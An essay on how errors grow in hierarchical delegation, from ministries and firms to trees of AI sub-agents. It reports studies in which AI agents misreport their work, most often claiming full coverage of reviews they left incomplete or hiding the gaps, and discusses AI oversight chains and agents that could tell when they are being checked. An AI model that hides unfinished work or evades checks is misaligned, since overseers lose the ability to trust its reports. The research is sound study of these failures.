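# Error Accumulation in Hierarchical Delegation, from Bureaucracies to AI Task Decomposition

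## Delegation through levels and the argument that errors multiply

Hierarchical delegation splits a large task into parts that pass down through several levels of people or machines, with results passing back up. Armies, firms and ministries have long worked this way because no single member can read or do everything. AI systems now do the same, with one language model dividing a request and starting other models to do the parts. Faults can arise at every hand-over, and error accumulation is their growth as levels are added. Under assumptions that hold in only some hierarchies, a short calculation shows that this growth must ruin any hierarchy that is deep enough.

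### A ministry and a tree of agents

Suppose a minister asks for a report on which of the country's road bridges need repair, how soon and at what cost. The head of the roads department divides the country among five regional directors. Each director divides a region among five district engineers, and each engineer sends out five inspectors. The 125 inspectors look at bridges and write down what they find. Each engineer condenses five sets of notes into a few pages, each director condenses five engineers' pages, and the head of the department writes the minister's report.

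A principal gives a task to a delegate, and a district engineer acts as both. The principal passes down a brief, and the delegate passes back a report. The head of department, who gives the final answer, is the root of the hierarchy, and the inspectors, who delegate nothing, are its leaves. Each level is a tier. Depth is the number of hand-overs between top and bottom, so the ministry, with four tiers, has a depth of three. Its fan-out, which students of firms call the span of control, is the number of delegates directly under one member, here five.

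The same request could go to an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools for searching, reading files and running programs. If every inspection file in the country were on disk, the agent could start five sub-agents, one per region, each of which starts five more, down to agents that read the files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a sub-agent normally starts without any of the earlier conversation. It gets a brief from its parent and standing material such as the project's written instructions, and it returns a summary when it finishes. By default, Claude Code allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation, which is just enough for the bridge tree. It also runs at most 20 sub-agents at once by default, so the agent would have to work through the country in parts. Users can change both limits.

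The permitted depth has changed during 2026. In June, OpenAI's *Subagents*, a manual page for the Codex coding agent, gave a default of one level and warned that deeper nesting could cause repeated fan-out, higher cost and less predictable behaviour. In July, Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gave a fixed limit of five levels, which the company has since replaced with an adjustable limit of three. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* also gives a default of five levels, and a sample configuration in it caps each agent at five children. OpenAI says that ChatGPT can delegate without a user's request at its "Ultra" setting. Research systems go deeper. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained a model to start copies of itself, and it did so up to ten levels down.

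The main reason for this nesting is the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can attend to at once. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) reduce the mechanism to two operations. A "call" pauses the parent and opens a fresh context that holds only the subtask. A "return" discards that context, including all its reasoning, and adds only the answer to the parent's text, so the parent receives the answer without the work behind it. They prove that any computable problem can be broken up this way, with each piece needing exponentially less context than one unbroken run. The construction relies on every call returning the right answer, and it may need an enormous depth of nested calls.

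Checking the work runs into the same problem of volume. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) observes that the capacity of human oversight depends on the reviewers' workload and the evidence they have, and one reader will not get through the output of 155 sub-agents. So developers use AI to check AI. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes systems in which a manager agent reviews the workers' output and can send it back. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer sub-agent that starts a separate verifier for each finding. The reviewer needs checking too, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the monitor in a chain of agents is often another agent. The result is an oversight chain, in which each overseer checks the next. Another reason to build one is that a person who cannot judge a strong model's work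 might still be able to judge a weaker model that helps to check it. A wrong verdict can travel along an oversight chain just as a wrong bridge rating travels up the ministry, and the errors multiply in the same way.

### The calculation

The link error rate, ε, is the probability that one hand-over turns correct content into wrong content. The probability that a hand-over is right is therefore p = 1 − ε. If this probability is the same for every hand-over, whatever happened at the earlier ones, then two hand-overs are both right with probability p × p, and all k hand-overs in a chain are right with probability p^k.

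At p = 0.95, a chain of ten is right 60% of the time. Wang and colleagues give the example of p = 0.99, where the chance that the whole chain is right drops below one half at the 69th step. For any p below 1, that chance tends to zero as the chain grows. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds an upper bound, (1 − ε)^k ≤ e^(−εk), where ε is the error rate and k is the number of hand-overs. After 1/ε hand-overs, the chain is therefore right at most 37% of the time. That is 100 hand-overs at an error rate of 1% and ten at 10%.

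Engineers have used the formula since the Second World War. According to a reliability handbook available from NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ships and their systems, it came from the team behind the German V-1 missile. Erich Pieruschka noted that if one element survives with probability 1/x, then n identical elements all survive with probability (1/x)^n. In the general version, often called Lusser's law after his colleague Robert Lusser, the reliability of a series system is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. The system can therefore be less reliable than its least reliable part.

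*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the formula to AI delegation, where a request goes from a user to an orchestrator (the agent that hands out the work), then to a specialist, then to a tool. If each hop loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of five hops loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. The 3% is assumed for illustration.

### What the calculation takes for granted

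The step from "each hand-over is slightly unreliable" to "deep hierarchies fail" needs five premises.

1. Every hand-over adds error. A summary written afresh at each tier plausibly does. A photograph of a cracked girder that travels up as an unaltered file does not, and for that item the number of tiers is irrelevant.

2. No later member repairs an error. A district engineer who knows that a bridge was rebuilt last year, and strikes out an inspector's "poor", breaks this premise.

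3. Errors at different places are independent. Without independence there is still a product to compute, but each factor has to be the chance that a hand-over succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, and that chance may differ from step to step. Wang and colleagues note that dependence can push the true figure well above or well below p^k. In the extreme case all the inspectors, engineers and directors rely on one form, which is faulty with probability 1%, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The whole report is then right 99% of the time, however many links it has. The price is that comparing two inspectors' answers would reveal nothing.

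4. Any single error spoils the result. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* makes this an explicit condition: the final answer is correct if and only if every step is. A proof may be like that. A list of 125 bridge ratings with one wrong entry is still a useful list.

5. Errors are accidents. An inspector who skipped a bridge and wrote "satisfactory" made no slip, and will have picked a bridge that nobody was likely to revisit. Economists call this hidden action: the principal sees the report and cannot see the work. No fixed p describes it, because the error rate now depends on what the delegate gains and on the chance of getting caught.

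A deep hierarchy is safer than the p^k estimate because it repairs errors and tolerates small faults. If errors are deliberate, however, it can be much less safe than that estimate, because they fall where checking is weakest.

### How long is the chain?

The value of k is easy to get wrong because a hierarchy has many more links in total than on any one path. The ministry's 156 members are joined by 155 links: 5 at the top, 25 in the middle and 125 at the bottom. With fan-out b and depth d, the total is b + b² + … + b^d. Only three links lie between any one inspector and the root. If each link holds with probability 99%, counting the brief down and the report back as one hand-over, a given inspector's finding arrives intact 97% of the time, while all 155 links hold only 21% of the time.

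| Depth (fan-out 5) | Links in the tree | One finding arrives intact | Every link holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% | 95% |
| 2 | 30 | 98% | 74% |
| 3 | 155 | 97% | 21% |
| 4 | 780 | 96% | 0.04% |

The third column loses about one point per tier. The last column collapses, because the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth.

Which column matters depends on the task. If the minister wants a list of bridges in poor condition, each finding has its own value and the path matters. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models this kind of task for AI agents. Findings enter at the leaves, and every member above writes one summary. A member's retention is the share of the findings it receives that survive into its own report. The chance that a finding reaches the root is the product of the retentions along its path. Summing these products over all the leaves gives the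 expected number of findings in the final answer. In the ministry, with 99% retention at each link and one finding per inspector, that is about 121 out of 125.

Failures at each tier of links damage roughly 1% of the findings on average, but a single failure damages more findings the higher it occurs, from one inspector's finding at the bottom to a whole region's 25 at the top. There is a 5% chance that at least one of the five regional links fails, so a minister could receive a report that is excellent on four regions and worthless on the fifth.

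Other questions need every piece. "Can a 44-tonne lorry use every bridge on the national network?" has a wrong answer if one weak bridge drops out on the way up, and a misplaced decimal point in one district can wreck the national repair bill. Here the 21% is the relevant figure, at least as long as nobody repairs anything. Flattening the hierarchy would not help much. If all 125 inspectors reported straight to the head of department, each finding would arrive 99% of the time, but all 125 links would hold only 28% of the time. The low figure comes mostly from the size of the job, and depth contributes little to it. (The comparison also flatters the flat ministry, since it supposes that one person can read 125 reports as carefully as five.)

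The total number of delegates also matters when they can act as well as report. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly (2026)* argues that when agents start further agents, each one with authority to act adds another opportunity for an irreversible failure. If every agent in the bridge tree could overwrite inspection files, a leaf could destroy a record before any report went up, however far it was from the root.

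### Omission, distortion and the wrong question

A single error rate lumps together faults that a principal would have to catch in different ways.

Omission is the loss of true content. An inspector notes a worn bearing, but the engineer, who has to fit five sets of notes on three pages, leaves it out. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes an AI search in which an orchestrator told a second agent to fetch growth figures from the World Bank's website. The second agent could not open a page because the site's policy barred robots, and it did not report the failure. The orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Omissions are hard for the principal to detect because every sentence in the report may be true. To find one, the principal needs some idea of what the report should contain.

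Distortion occurs when content changes as it is passed on. Wang and colleagues give the example of a summary that changes "not checked" to "verified". In the ministry, an inspector's "could not get under the deck, no visible damage from the road" might become "no damage" one tier up. A principal can catch this by checking the original notes, if the report still shows where the statement came from. When a result adds figures together or rests on a single claim, distortion harms it more than omission does, because a false entry looks just like a true one.

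A delegate can also answer the wrong question. Suppose the head of department asks for bridges that need repair, and a regional director sends down a request for bridges already scheduled for repair. The answer may be complete and accurate but useless. He's model treats this risk separately from loss in summaries, because an agent that does all the work itself writes no brief that could be misread. Sometimes the principal is at fault. *Lost in Delegation* notes that models add unsupported information to the queries they delegate, so the delegate works from a premise that nobody established. Comparing the report with the brief will reveal a delegate's misreading, but not a principal's mistake in writing the brief. Before any report comes back up, one director's misreading sends five engineers and 25 inspectors after the wrong bridges, even if they all do their own jobs perfectly.

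## Instructions passed down: how control is lost between levels

In the 1960s, economists began studying misread and altered orders, and they came to expect them in any organization with many levels, however careful its managers.

Gordon Tullock, in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), compared a chain of command to the children's game of whispering down the lane. In the passage, which Econlib quotes, he says that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain. Strictly, the share of the order that survives shrinks exponentially, and the error levels off as less remains to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each official passes on 90% of an order's content. Then 73% survives three hand-overs, 53% survives six and 35% survives ten. If each official passes on 80%, the figures are 51%, 26% and 11%.

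A message can be garbled by accident, but officials may also have reasons to change it. *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (Downs, 1964) summarises a theory built on those reasons, which Downs set out in full in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). An order from the top is general, so each official has to work out what it implies for the people below. Downs held that officials do this in ways that benefit themselves, their own section or a policy they care about. For example, a director told to find unsafe bridges might ask engineers to record every crack if he wants a bigger budget, or to start with the bridges the public has complained about if he wants a quiet year. Either instruction would comply with the order. But Downs concluded that if each level changes the order a little further, most of what people do at the bottom may have nothing to do with what those at the top wanted.

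Officials can distort orders without being selfish. Some of those Downs described want promotion or security, but others are "zealots" for a particular policy or loyal to their department. Downs expected organizations to respond by recruiting people who already share their goals and by opening channels that skip the middle levels. He also warned that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another, and gave the US Bureau of the Budget as an example.

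Campbell (2014) lists a "Law of Diminishing Control" among Downs's conclusions, under which control weakens as an organization grows. Larger organizations need more levels of management because one manager can oversee only so many people.

### How many levels a firm can afford

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses this weakening of orders as they pass down to model how large a firm should grow. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), a survey of the economics of supervision, sets out the simplest version of that model.

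Let s be the span of control and d the number of hand-overs between the owner and the production workers, so there are s^d production workers. If a fraction a of effort still serves the owner's aims after one hand-over, then a^d does after d hand-overs, and useful output is s^d × a^d, or (as)^d. Each unit of output sells for P.

Production workers earn a wage w, and people at each higher level earn β times as much as those directly below them. The wage bill is therefore

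w × (s^d + βs^(d−1) + … + β^d) = w × (s^(d+1) − β^(d+1)) / (s − β).

When β is well below s, the second term in the bracket on the right is small, and leaving it out gives

profit ≈ P(as)^d − w × s^(d+1) / (s − β).

An extra level raises both terms. Profit peaks where they grow at the same rate, which means setting the derivative with respect to d to zero:

a^d = (w/P) × s/(s − β) × ln s / ln(as).

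Taking logarithms gives the best depth:

d* = ln[(w/P) × s/(s − β) × ln s / ln(as)] / ln a.

The formula needs as to be greater than 1, since otherwise an extra level would not even raise output.

In an example firm with the ministry's span of five, each hand-over loses a tenth of the effort, each level earns 1.5 times as much as the one below, and a worker's full effort is worth 2.5 times the worker's wage. The three factors in the square bracket are 0.4, 1.43 and 1.07, which multiply to 0.611. Dividing ln 0.611 by ln 0.9 gives a best depth of 4.67. A real firm's depth must be a whole number, and we can find the best one by using the exact wage bill, including the small term. The unit of money is one production worker's wage.

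| Hand-overs | Production workers | Effort that still serves the owner | Value of output | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 227.8 | 177.1 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 625 | 66% | 1,025.2 | 890.7 | 134.5 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | 4,613.2 | 4,461.0 | 152.2 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | 20,759.4 | 22,316.5 | −1,557.1 |

Profit is highest with five hand-overs. The fifth raises profit by only 13% while multiplying the production workforce by five, and a sixth would bankrupt the firm.

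In this example, each new level multiplies output by 4.5 and the wage bill by about five. The firm stops growing because the last workers cost more than they produce, even though 59% of their effort still serves the owner. This conclusion is milder than the one from p^k, where a single failure ruins everything, because a partly obeyed order still earns money here.

The model is much more useful for showing that a limit exists than for predicting where it lies. If each hand-over loses 5% of the effort instead of 10%, the best depth in the same firm rises from five to ten, and the number of production workers rises from 3,125 to almost ten million. An economist would have to know the loss per hand-over very precisely to predict the size of an actual firm.

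Williamson also extended the model to cover the choice between a tall firm and a flat one. In this version, the value of a falls as the span grows, because a manager with more subordinates has less time for each. Larger firms then have more levels and narrower spans, though Mookherjee suspects this result depends on the particular formula Williamson chose.

The model treats a as a given number and does not explain why control is lost. To motivate the model, Williamson pointed to psychology experiments in which information disappeared as it passed from person to person, even though each person was satisfied that nothing important had changed.

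Management writers often claim that only about 20% of a board's message reaches the shop floor. They usually repeat the figure without explaining what anyone measured or how, so it is poor evidence for any value of a. It is also hard to reconcile with the existence of large firms. Over five hand-overs, it would mean that 72% survives each one. If effort were lost at that rate in the example above, the firm could afford only one boss and five workers, so it would have no shop floor five levels down, although people can work usefully without remembering what the board said.

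### When losses do not build up

In Williamson's model, a worker six levels down serves the owner less well than a worker two levels down, because the losses at each level multiply. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) showed that this need not happen if the loss comes from workers idling and the remedy is to supervise them.

In their model, an owner checks workers at random. If she catches someone who worked only part of the week, she pays only for that part, while anyone she does not check gets the full wage. People work harder when a check is more likely. The owner's time is limited, so if she hires too many people, checks become rare and the work stops. A firm where she does all the supervising therefore has an optimal size.

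To grow further, she hires supervisors and checks on them as she used to check on the workers. They face the same wage and the same chance of a check as the workers did, so they choose the same effort. They will still be idle for part of the week, but she can make up for that by giving each supervisor fewer people to watch. The workers at the bottom then face the same chance of a check as they did in the small firm, and they work as hard. She can repeat this at every level. As long as supervising a first team pays better than doing the production work alone, each new level adds profit, and loss of control does not limit the size of the firm.

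The argument fails if employees can tell when someone is watching, because they then work only at those times. To keep ten people working all week, the firm needs ten full-time supervisors, who need ten more above them, and so on up to the owner, who has to do the work of ten supervisors herself. Loss of control may then limit the firm's size. But Mookherjee points out that the limit disappears if even some surprise checks are possible, because one supervisor can then keep several people working.

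The dispute with Williamson is about whether a fault at one level directly spoils the work below it. Mookherjee describes a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian that multiplies output by the effort of every supervisor in the chain. In this model the limit on size returns, provided nobody can be induced to work at full effort. Mookherjee objects that the model doesn't explain why an idle supervisor would do harm beyond letting subordinates idle. One possible reason is that supervisors also write their subordinates' instructions. A district engineer who is likely to be checked will inspect bridges diligently, but if the director lists the wrong bridges, the engineer will inspect those.

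Calvo and Wellisz also assume that supervisors report honestly. Jean Tirole observed in 1986 that a worker might bribe a supervisor to keep quiet. Such bribery can bring back a limit on the firm's size, depending on the firm's structure. In an example that Mookherjee credits to Datta, the limit returns because the firm has to grow by adding levels. In a model by Tsumagari, supervisors with overlapping areas check one another's reports, and the firm grows sideways without limit.

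### A test on American manufacturers

Canbäck (2003), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, looked for these losses in data on 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with sales above $500 million, with 1998 as the benchmark year. He was testing Williamson's broader 1975 theory that large firms suffer from alienated employees, insulated managers, weak incentives and distorted communication, but gain from economies of scale.

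None of the four ills is easy to observe, so Canbäck used proxies. He measured alienation by labour cost per employee, insulation by the age of the company and the tenure of its officers, and incentives by research spending as a share of sales. He measured distorted communication by the number of hierarchical levels, which he could establish for 386 of the firms. He then fitted structural equation models, which estimate several linked relationships at once, to see how these measures varied with size, growth and profitability.

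The results agreed with the theory. The four ills increased with firm size and were associated with slower growth and lower profitability, while economies of scale had the opposite effect. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so large firms did not perform clearly better or worse than smaller ones.

This is weak evidence that messages degrade on the way down. Canbäck used depth as his measure of distortion, so the study shows at most that taller firms did worse after he allowed for the other factors. Slow decisions or the cost of extra managers would produce the same pattern. All the data come from one period, so they cannot show what happens when a firm adds a level. Many values were missing, and he had labour costs for only 146 firms. The main model also fits the data poorly, with a chi-square statistic 9.3 times its degrees of freedom, when common rules of thumb set the limit at about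 three or five. The sample leaves out firms that bureaucracy had already destroyed, a problem that Canbäck's 2002 thesis tried to adjust for. The thesis also reports that no American business had more than ten hierarchical levels.

### Briefs between AI agents

Researchers can easily vary the intelligence of the directing agent in an AI hierarchy, which they could not do with the directors of a ministry. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, built a search system with one level of delegation, in which a planner breaks a question into simple sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a sub-agent that sees nothing else, searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia and returns a short answer with evidence. A separate model, the same in every run, writes the final answer from the original question, the sub-questions and the sub-agents' reports.

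In one example, the task was to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A strong planner first searched for his father, Alexander Montgomerie, and then for Alexander's mother, which produced the correct answer, Margaret Montgomerie. A weak planner first searched for Hugh's mother, and the sub-agent correctly returned Anne Livingstone. The planner then searched for Anne's parents, and the system answered "Helenor Hay", who was from his mother's side of the family. Every search returned a true fact. The model that wrote the final answer received both the original question and the mistaken sub-question but did not correct the mistake.

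To find out how common this pattern was, Cai and colleagues ran 3,869 questions from five collections and changed one role at a time. The score was the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has about 167 times as many.

| Planner | Sub-agent | Exact matches |
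|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.8% |

The better planner added about 11 points, and the better sub-agent then added only 2.6. Cai and colleagues could gain even those 2.6 points without a large sub-agent, by training the small model on selected examples of successful searches. The trained model matched the large one's score of 41.8% and used 37% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Williamson gave every hand-over the same a, but in this system a would depend heavily on who writes the brief and hardly at all on who receives it.

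Part of the contrast comes from the task. The planner had to ask sub-questions about a single fact, which leave a sub-agent little to get wrong. The planner also chose the follow-up questions and decided when to stop, so the 11 points reflect its planning as a whole, not only the wording of its briefs. In a deeper tree, the agents in the middle both receive and write briefs. If the result extends to such trees, which Cai and colleagues did not test, only the leaves can safely be small models.

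Even with these errors, the two-level system beat a single agent at all six model sizes, by 4.5 to 8.6 points, when the same model filled both roles. The hand-over introduced a new kind of error, but it also kept search results out of the planner's context, and in these tests that helped more than the errors hurt.

### Instructions that wear away

A brief can't decay gradually over a single hand-over. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that delegate dozens of times in a row. Its test simulates a student's semester in 1,284 consecutive tasks. No model can keep the whole semester in its context, so the work passes down a chain with a fan-out of one. When an agent's context fills up, it hands all the remaining work to a fresh copy of itself, which later does the same.

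The researchers compared two ways of writing the brief. Their own framework, JAZ, stores the original instructions and the full history as data that an agent can pass on by reference, so the next agent can read the original text. In the comparison version, each agent had to copy its instructions into the next agent's brief and keep its own record of events. Both versions ran on the same small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

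An exam question near the end of the semester was about fictional protocols covered in a lecture 497 tasks earlier. In one run, the JAZ agent that reached the question was at depth 70, after 69 delegations. It searched the history for the protocols' names, found the lectures and answered correctly on its next turn. The agent in the comparison version did not search. The original instructions in that version had included directions for keeping a history and a warning that the exams covered fictional material from the lectures, but both were lost after dozens of copies. Without them, the agent had no indication that it needed to look anything up, so it answered from general knowledge and was wrong.

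Across the 207 graded tasks that depended on something from more than 50 tasks earlier, the JAZ agents passed 69.9% and the agents that copied passed 32.0%. Lost instructions explain an unknown part of that gap, because the copying agents often lacked the history as well. Li and colleagues traced how the instructions disappeared only in that one exam question, so nobody has yet measured how much of a brief each copy loses. The rate need not have been high, since even a 1% chance of error per copy leaves an instruction only about a 50% chance of surviving 69 copies.

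A rate that low does little harm over the bridge ministry's three hand-overs, so copying errors are mainly a danger in long chains. They are also the easiest loss to prevent, because the text does not decay if every agent can read the original, however deep the hierarchy. Claude Code does something similar when it gives a sub-agent the project's written instructions along with the brief.

Delegates who can read the original instruction still need a brief. The head of the roads department can send the minister's letter unchanged to all 125 inspectors, but someone still has to tell each inspector which bridges to visit. Downs located the trouble in this step, where a general order becomes a specific one, and so did Cai and colleagues. The original text gives the delegate a chance to notice when the brief doesn't match it. The sub-agent that looked up Anne Livingstone couldn't notice the mismatch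 because it had never seen the word "paternal".

### Self-interest and its substitutes

Much of Downs's theory concerns officials' careers. Officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and they want income, prestige and a quiet life. A sub-agent that exists for only one task has no career, and nothing in the two experiments suggests that any agent distorted its instructions for its own benefit. The weak planner made its error because it misunderstood a family relationship.

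A delegate can still depart from its instructions when it has no interests of its own. Cai and colleagues also tested a sub-agent that other researchers had trained to answer whole questions alone. Given a narrow sub-question, it tended to make a new plan and search too much. It did well on exact matches, at 41.5%, but when a model judged whether the answers were right in substance, it scored lower than the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the sub-agent's training and its new job. Its behaviour resembles that of the official Downs called a zealot, who also arrives with fixed ideas about how to do the work.

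His advice to recruit people with shared goals looks easy to follow when every agent is a copy of one model, since the copies may well share the same goals. But they are also likely to misread the same sentence in the same way. If the planner misread a family tree, its delegates would then misread it too.

Calvo and Wellisz's result applies least well to AI agents. Their firm can grow without limit because the threat of a check changes what people choose to do. That threat could matter for an AI agent that deliberately cut corners, though an agent that could recognise when someone was checking would be like the employees who work only while watched. But the threat of a check will not help a small model that doesn't know what "paternal grandmother" means. Checking helps with such mistakes only if the checker finds and corrects the error before the next agent acts on it.

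## Reports passed up: what is left out and how doubt disappears

A checker can correct a mistake only if some sign of it reaches them. In a hierarchy, that sign has to come through reports, which members shorten at every level.

### What honest writers leave out

Suppose every member of the bridge ministry writes one page. Officials then have to cut four-fifths of the text at each tier, and the minister reads less than 1% as much text as the inspectors wrote.

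A flat ministry would need the same overall compression, since one person would still have to turn 125 pages into one. Levels change who chooses what to leave out. Suppose one make of bearing is wearing out early, and each district has a single case. Each of the 25 engineers sees one worn bearing, sensibly ranks it below a cracked girder and leaves it out, so nobody higher up learns that the country has 25 failing bearings of the same make. A single reader of all 125 pages might have noticed the pattern.

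Writers also choose what to include with a reader in mind, and may start doing so before they write anything. In an experiment that Zimmerman and Bauer published in 1956, people who expected to address a particular audience were tested a week later and remembered more of the arguments that suited its views. Critics pointed out that the participants thought they were preparing for a speech competition, which gave them a reason to collect agreeable arguments. An official writing for a superior has much the same reason to do so.

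### When bad news costs the sender

In 1962 William Read published a study of 52 pairs of managers in three large companies, each pair consisting of a subordinate and their immediate superior. He asked both how difficult the subordinate's work problems were, and took close agreement as a sign that the subordinate had been reporting accurately. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two agreed. This pattern was stronger among subordinates who distrusted their superiors, but it also appeared among those who trusted them.

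Read's evidence is a correlation, and ambitious managers might see their problems differently. Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts came closer to establishing a cause in 1974, with three laboratory experiments that varied the direction of information and how much the sender trusted the recipient. Senders who distrusted the recipient withheld more of the information that reflected badly on themselves. However, the participants were playing roles, with no real promotion at stake.

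Both studies concern a single hand-over, so they don't show whether people hold back more when there are more levels above them. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (2014) describes two conflicting answers. Information economists expected middle managers in taller firms to pass more suggestions up, to avoid losing a good one. Organizational psychologists disagreed. If the economists are right, each member's retention rises as the hierarchy grows, which offsets some of the loss from the extra tier.

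### The Challenger estimates

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report about the shuttle's reliability. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that odds of 1 in 100,000 would mean NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

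Richard Feynman's appendix to the Rogers Commission report on the Challenger accident includes several estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center put it at 1 in 300, and the managers they reported to put it at 1 in 100,000. The estimate from the manufacturer was 1 in 10,000, while an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. For the loss of a shuttle from any cause, working engineers had given estimates of roughly 1 in 100, which is close to the final record of two losses in 135 missions.

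The gap at Marshall is a factor of more than 300 between people and their own superiors, so it arose over very few levels of hierarchy. It doesn't look like the gradual loss that multiplying retention rates across levels would produce. Feynman suggested that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability, perhaps to keep the money coming, or had barely communicated with their engineers. If they exaggerated, the gap was not a transmission error, and a shorter hierarchy would not have reduced it.

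NASA's readiness reviews had four levels, with contractors at the bottom and headquarters at the top. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. Their own managers overruled them after a long call with NASA's Marshall centre, one level up. The officials on the top two levels, who made the final decision, never heard about the objection. The number of levels mattered because a warning can stop at any of them, and this one stopped at Marshall. But the Commission also criticised Marshall's habit of keeping serious problems to itself, and a more open centre in the same position might have passed the warning on. We can't tell from a single disaster how much was due to having four levels and how much to Marshall being one of them.

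### Agents that do not admit to unfinished work

AI agents are bad at reporting that they have not finished, even though they have no promotion to lose. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of 100 to 519 documents or program files and write a one-page brief. The tasks included a security audit, a check of mathematical proofs and a plan for a software team. Each collection fitted into the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip a file for lack of room. The researchers then compared each brief with the record of which files the agent had opened.

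The standard for counting a file as opened was generous, since one line that appeared in no other file was enough. A review was incomplete if the agent left any file unopened. An incomplete review was misleading if the final report claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

In Smyth and colleagues' controlled experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI did the same five tasks under two instructions. One told the agent to give substantial parts of the work to sub-agents and combine their findings, and the other told it to do everything itself. Each instruction was used in 600 runs. The total for reading included what sub-agents read. The run counts below are calculated from the percentages reported for each model.

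| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that opened every file | 258 | 405 |
| Incomplete, and the report disclosed it | 66 | 12 |
| Incomplete, and the report left it out | 69 | 85 |
| Incomplete, and the report claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |

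Delegation improved the work on every measure, but it also made incomplete reviews more likely to mislead, raising the share that did from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs because delegation left far fewer reviews incomplete.

Someone who reads only the final report needs to know how far to trust one that mentions no gap. Without delegation, 534 reports mentioned no gap, and 258 of those reviews (48%) were complete. With delegation, 588 reports mentioned no gap, and 405 of those reviews (69%) were complete. A principal should therefore prefer the delegated review, but should still expect nearly one in three reports that mention no gap to be wrong about coverage. The principal also loses warnings, because honest admissions of a gap, which would have prompted a second look, fell from 66 to 12 with delegation.

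Selection may explain some of that drop. Delegation completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps, and the reviews that remained incomplete may be of a kind that agents rarely admit to. Among incomplete reviews, misleading reports clearly increased only for the Anthropic models, since the OpenAI models were already above 90% without delegation. A false claim could plausibly have begun with either a sub-agent or the main agent, and the measure can't distinguish the two because it pools everyone's reading. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model can relay sub-agents' claims to users without checking them.

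A larger experiment with 12 models let agents choose whether to delegate. In runs where agents falsely claimed a complete review, they missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% in runs where they had opened every file.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that agents do this because of how they are trained. Graders who see only a convincing final report, and not the work behind it, may give a lower mark to a report that admits a gap than to one that hides it. The agent would then have been penalized for bad news after all, in training, before it ever met its principal. The researchers did not test this. OpenAI has tried rewarding an earlier model for admitting failure, but the later OpenAI models in the larger experiment still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

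### Claims outlast their caveats

Besides leaving out findings, a report can keep a finding but lose the information about how far to trust it. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) measured these two losses separately in experiments with more than 5,000 people. Their paper, *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, first circulated in 2024 as *Lost in Transmission*.

Participants listened to two spoken forecasts of about a minute each, one about house prices in an American city and one about a retailer's revenue. The researchers varied each forecast's level (whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall) and its reliability. The more reliable speakers were fluent, well sourced and confident, while the less reliable ones hesitated, cited poor sources or admitted to knowing little. Participants then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on. They had a better chance of winning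 $20 the more closely their message's effect on listeners' beliefs matched the original's. A second group heard either the originals or the relayed messages, and judged the level and reliability of the original forecast.

Relaying a forecast once reduced listeners' sensitivity to its level by 34% and to its reliability by 91%. Nearly every relayed message mentioned which way the forecast pointed, but only about a third gave any indication of how reliable it was. Even the longest tenth of the messages, which were about as long as the originals, mentioned reliability less than 30% of the time, so length does not explain the omission. The gap also appeared when the original speakers gave their confidence as a percentage. In a later version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues (2026) report that the loss of reliability was more than twice the loss of the claim itself, compared with about three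 times in the 2025 version.

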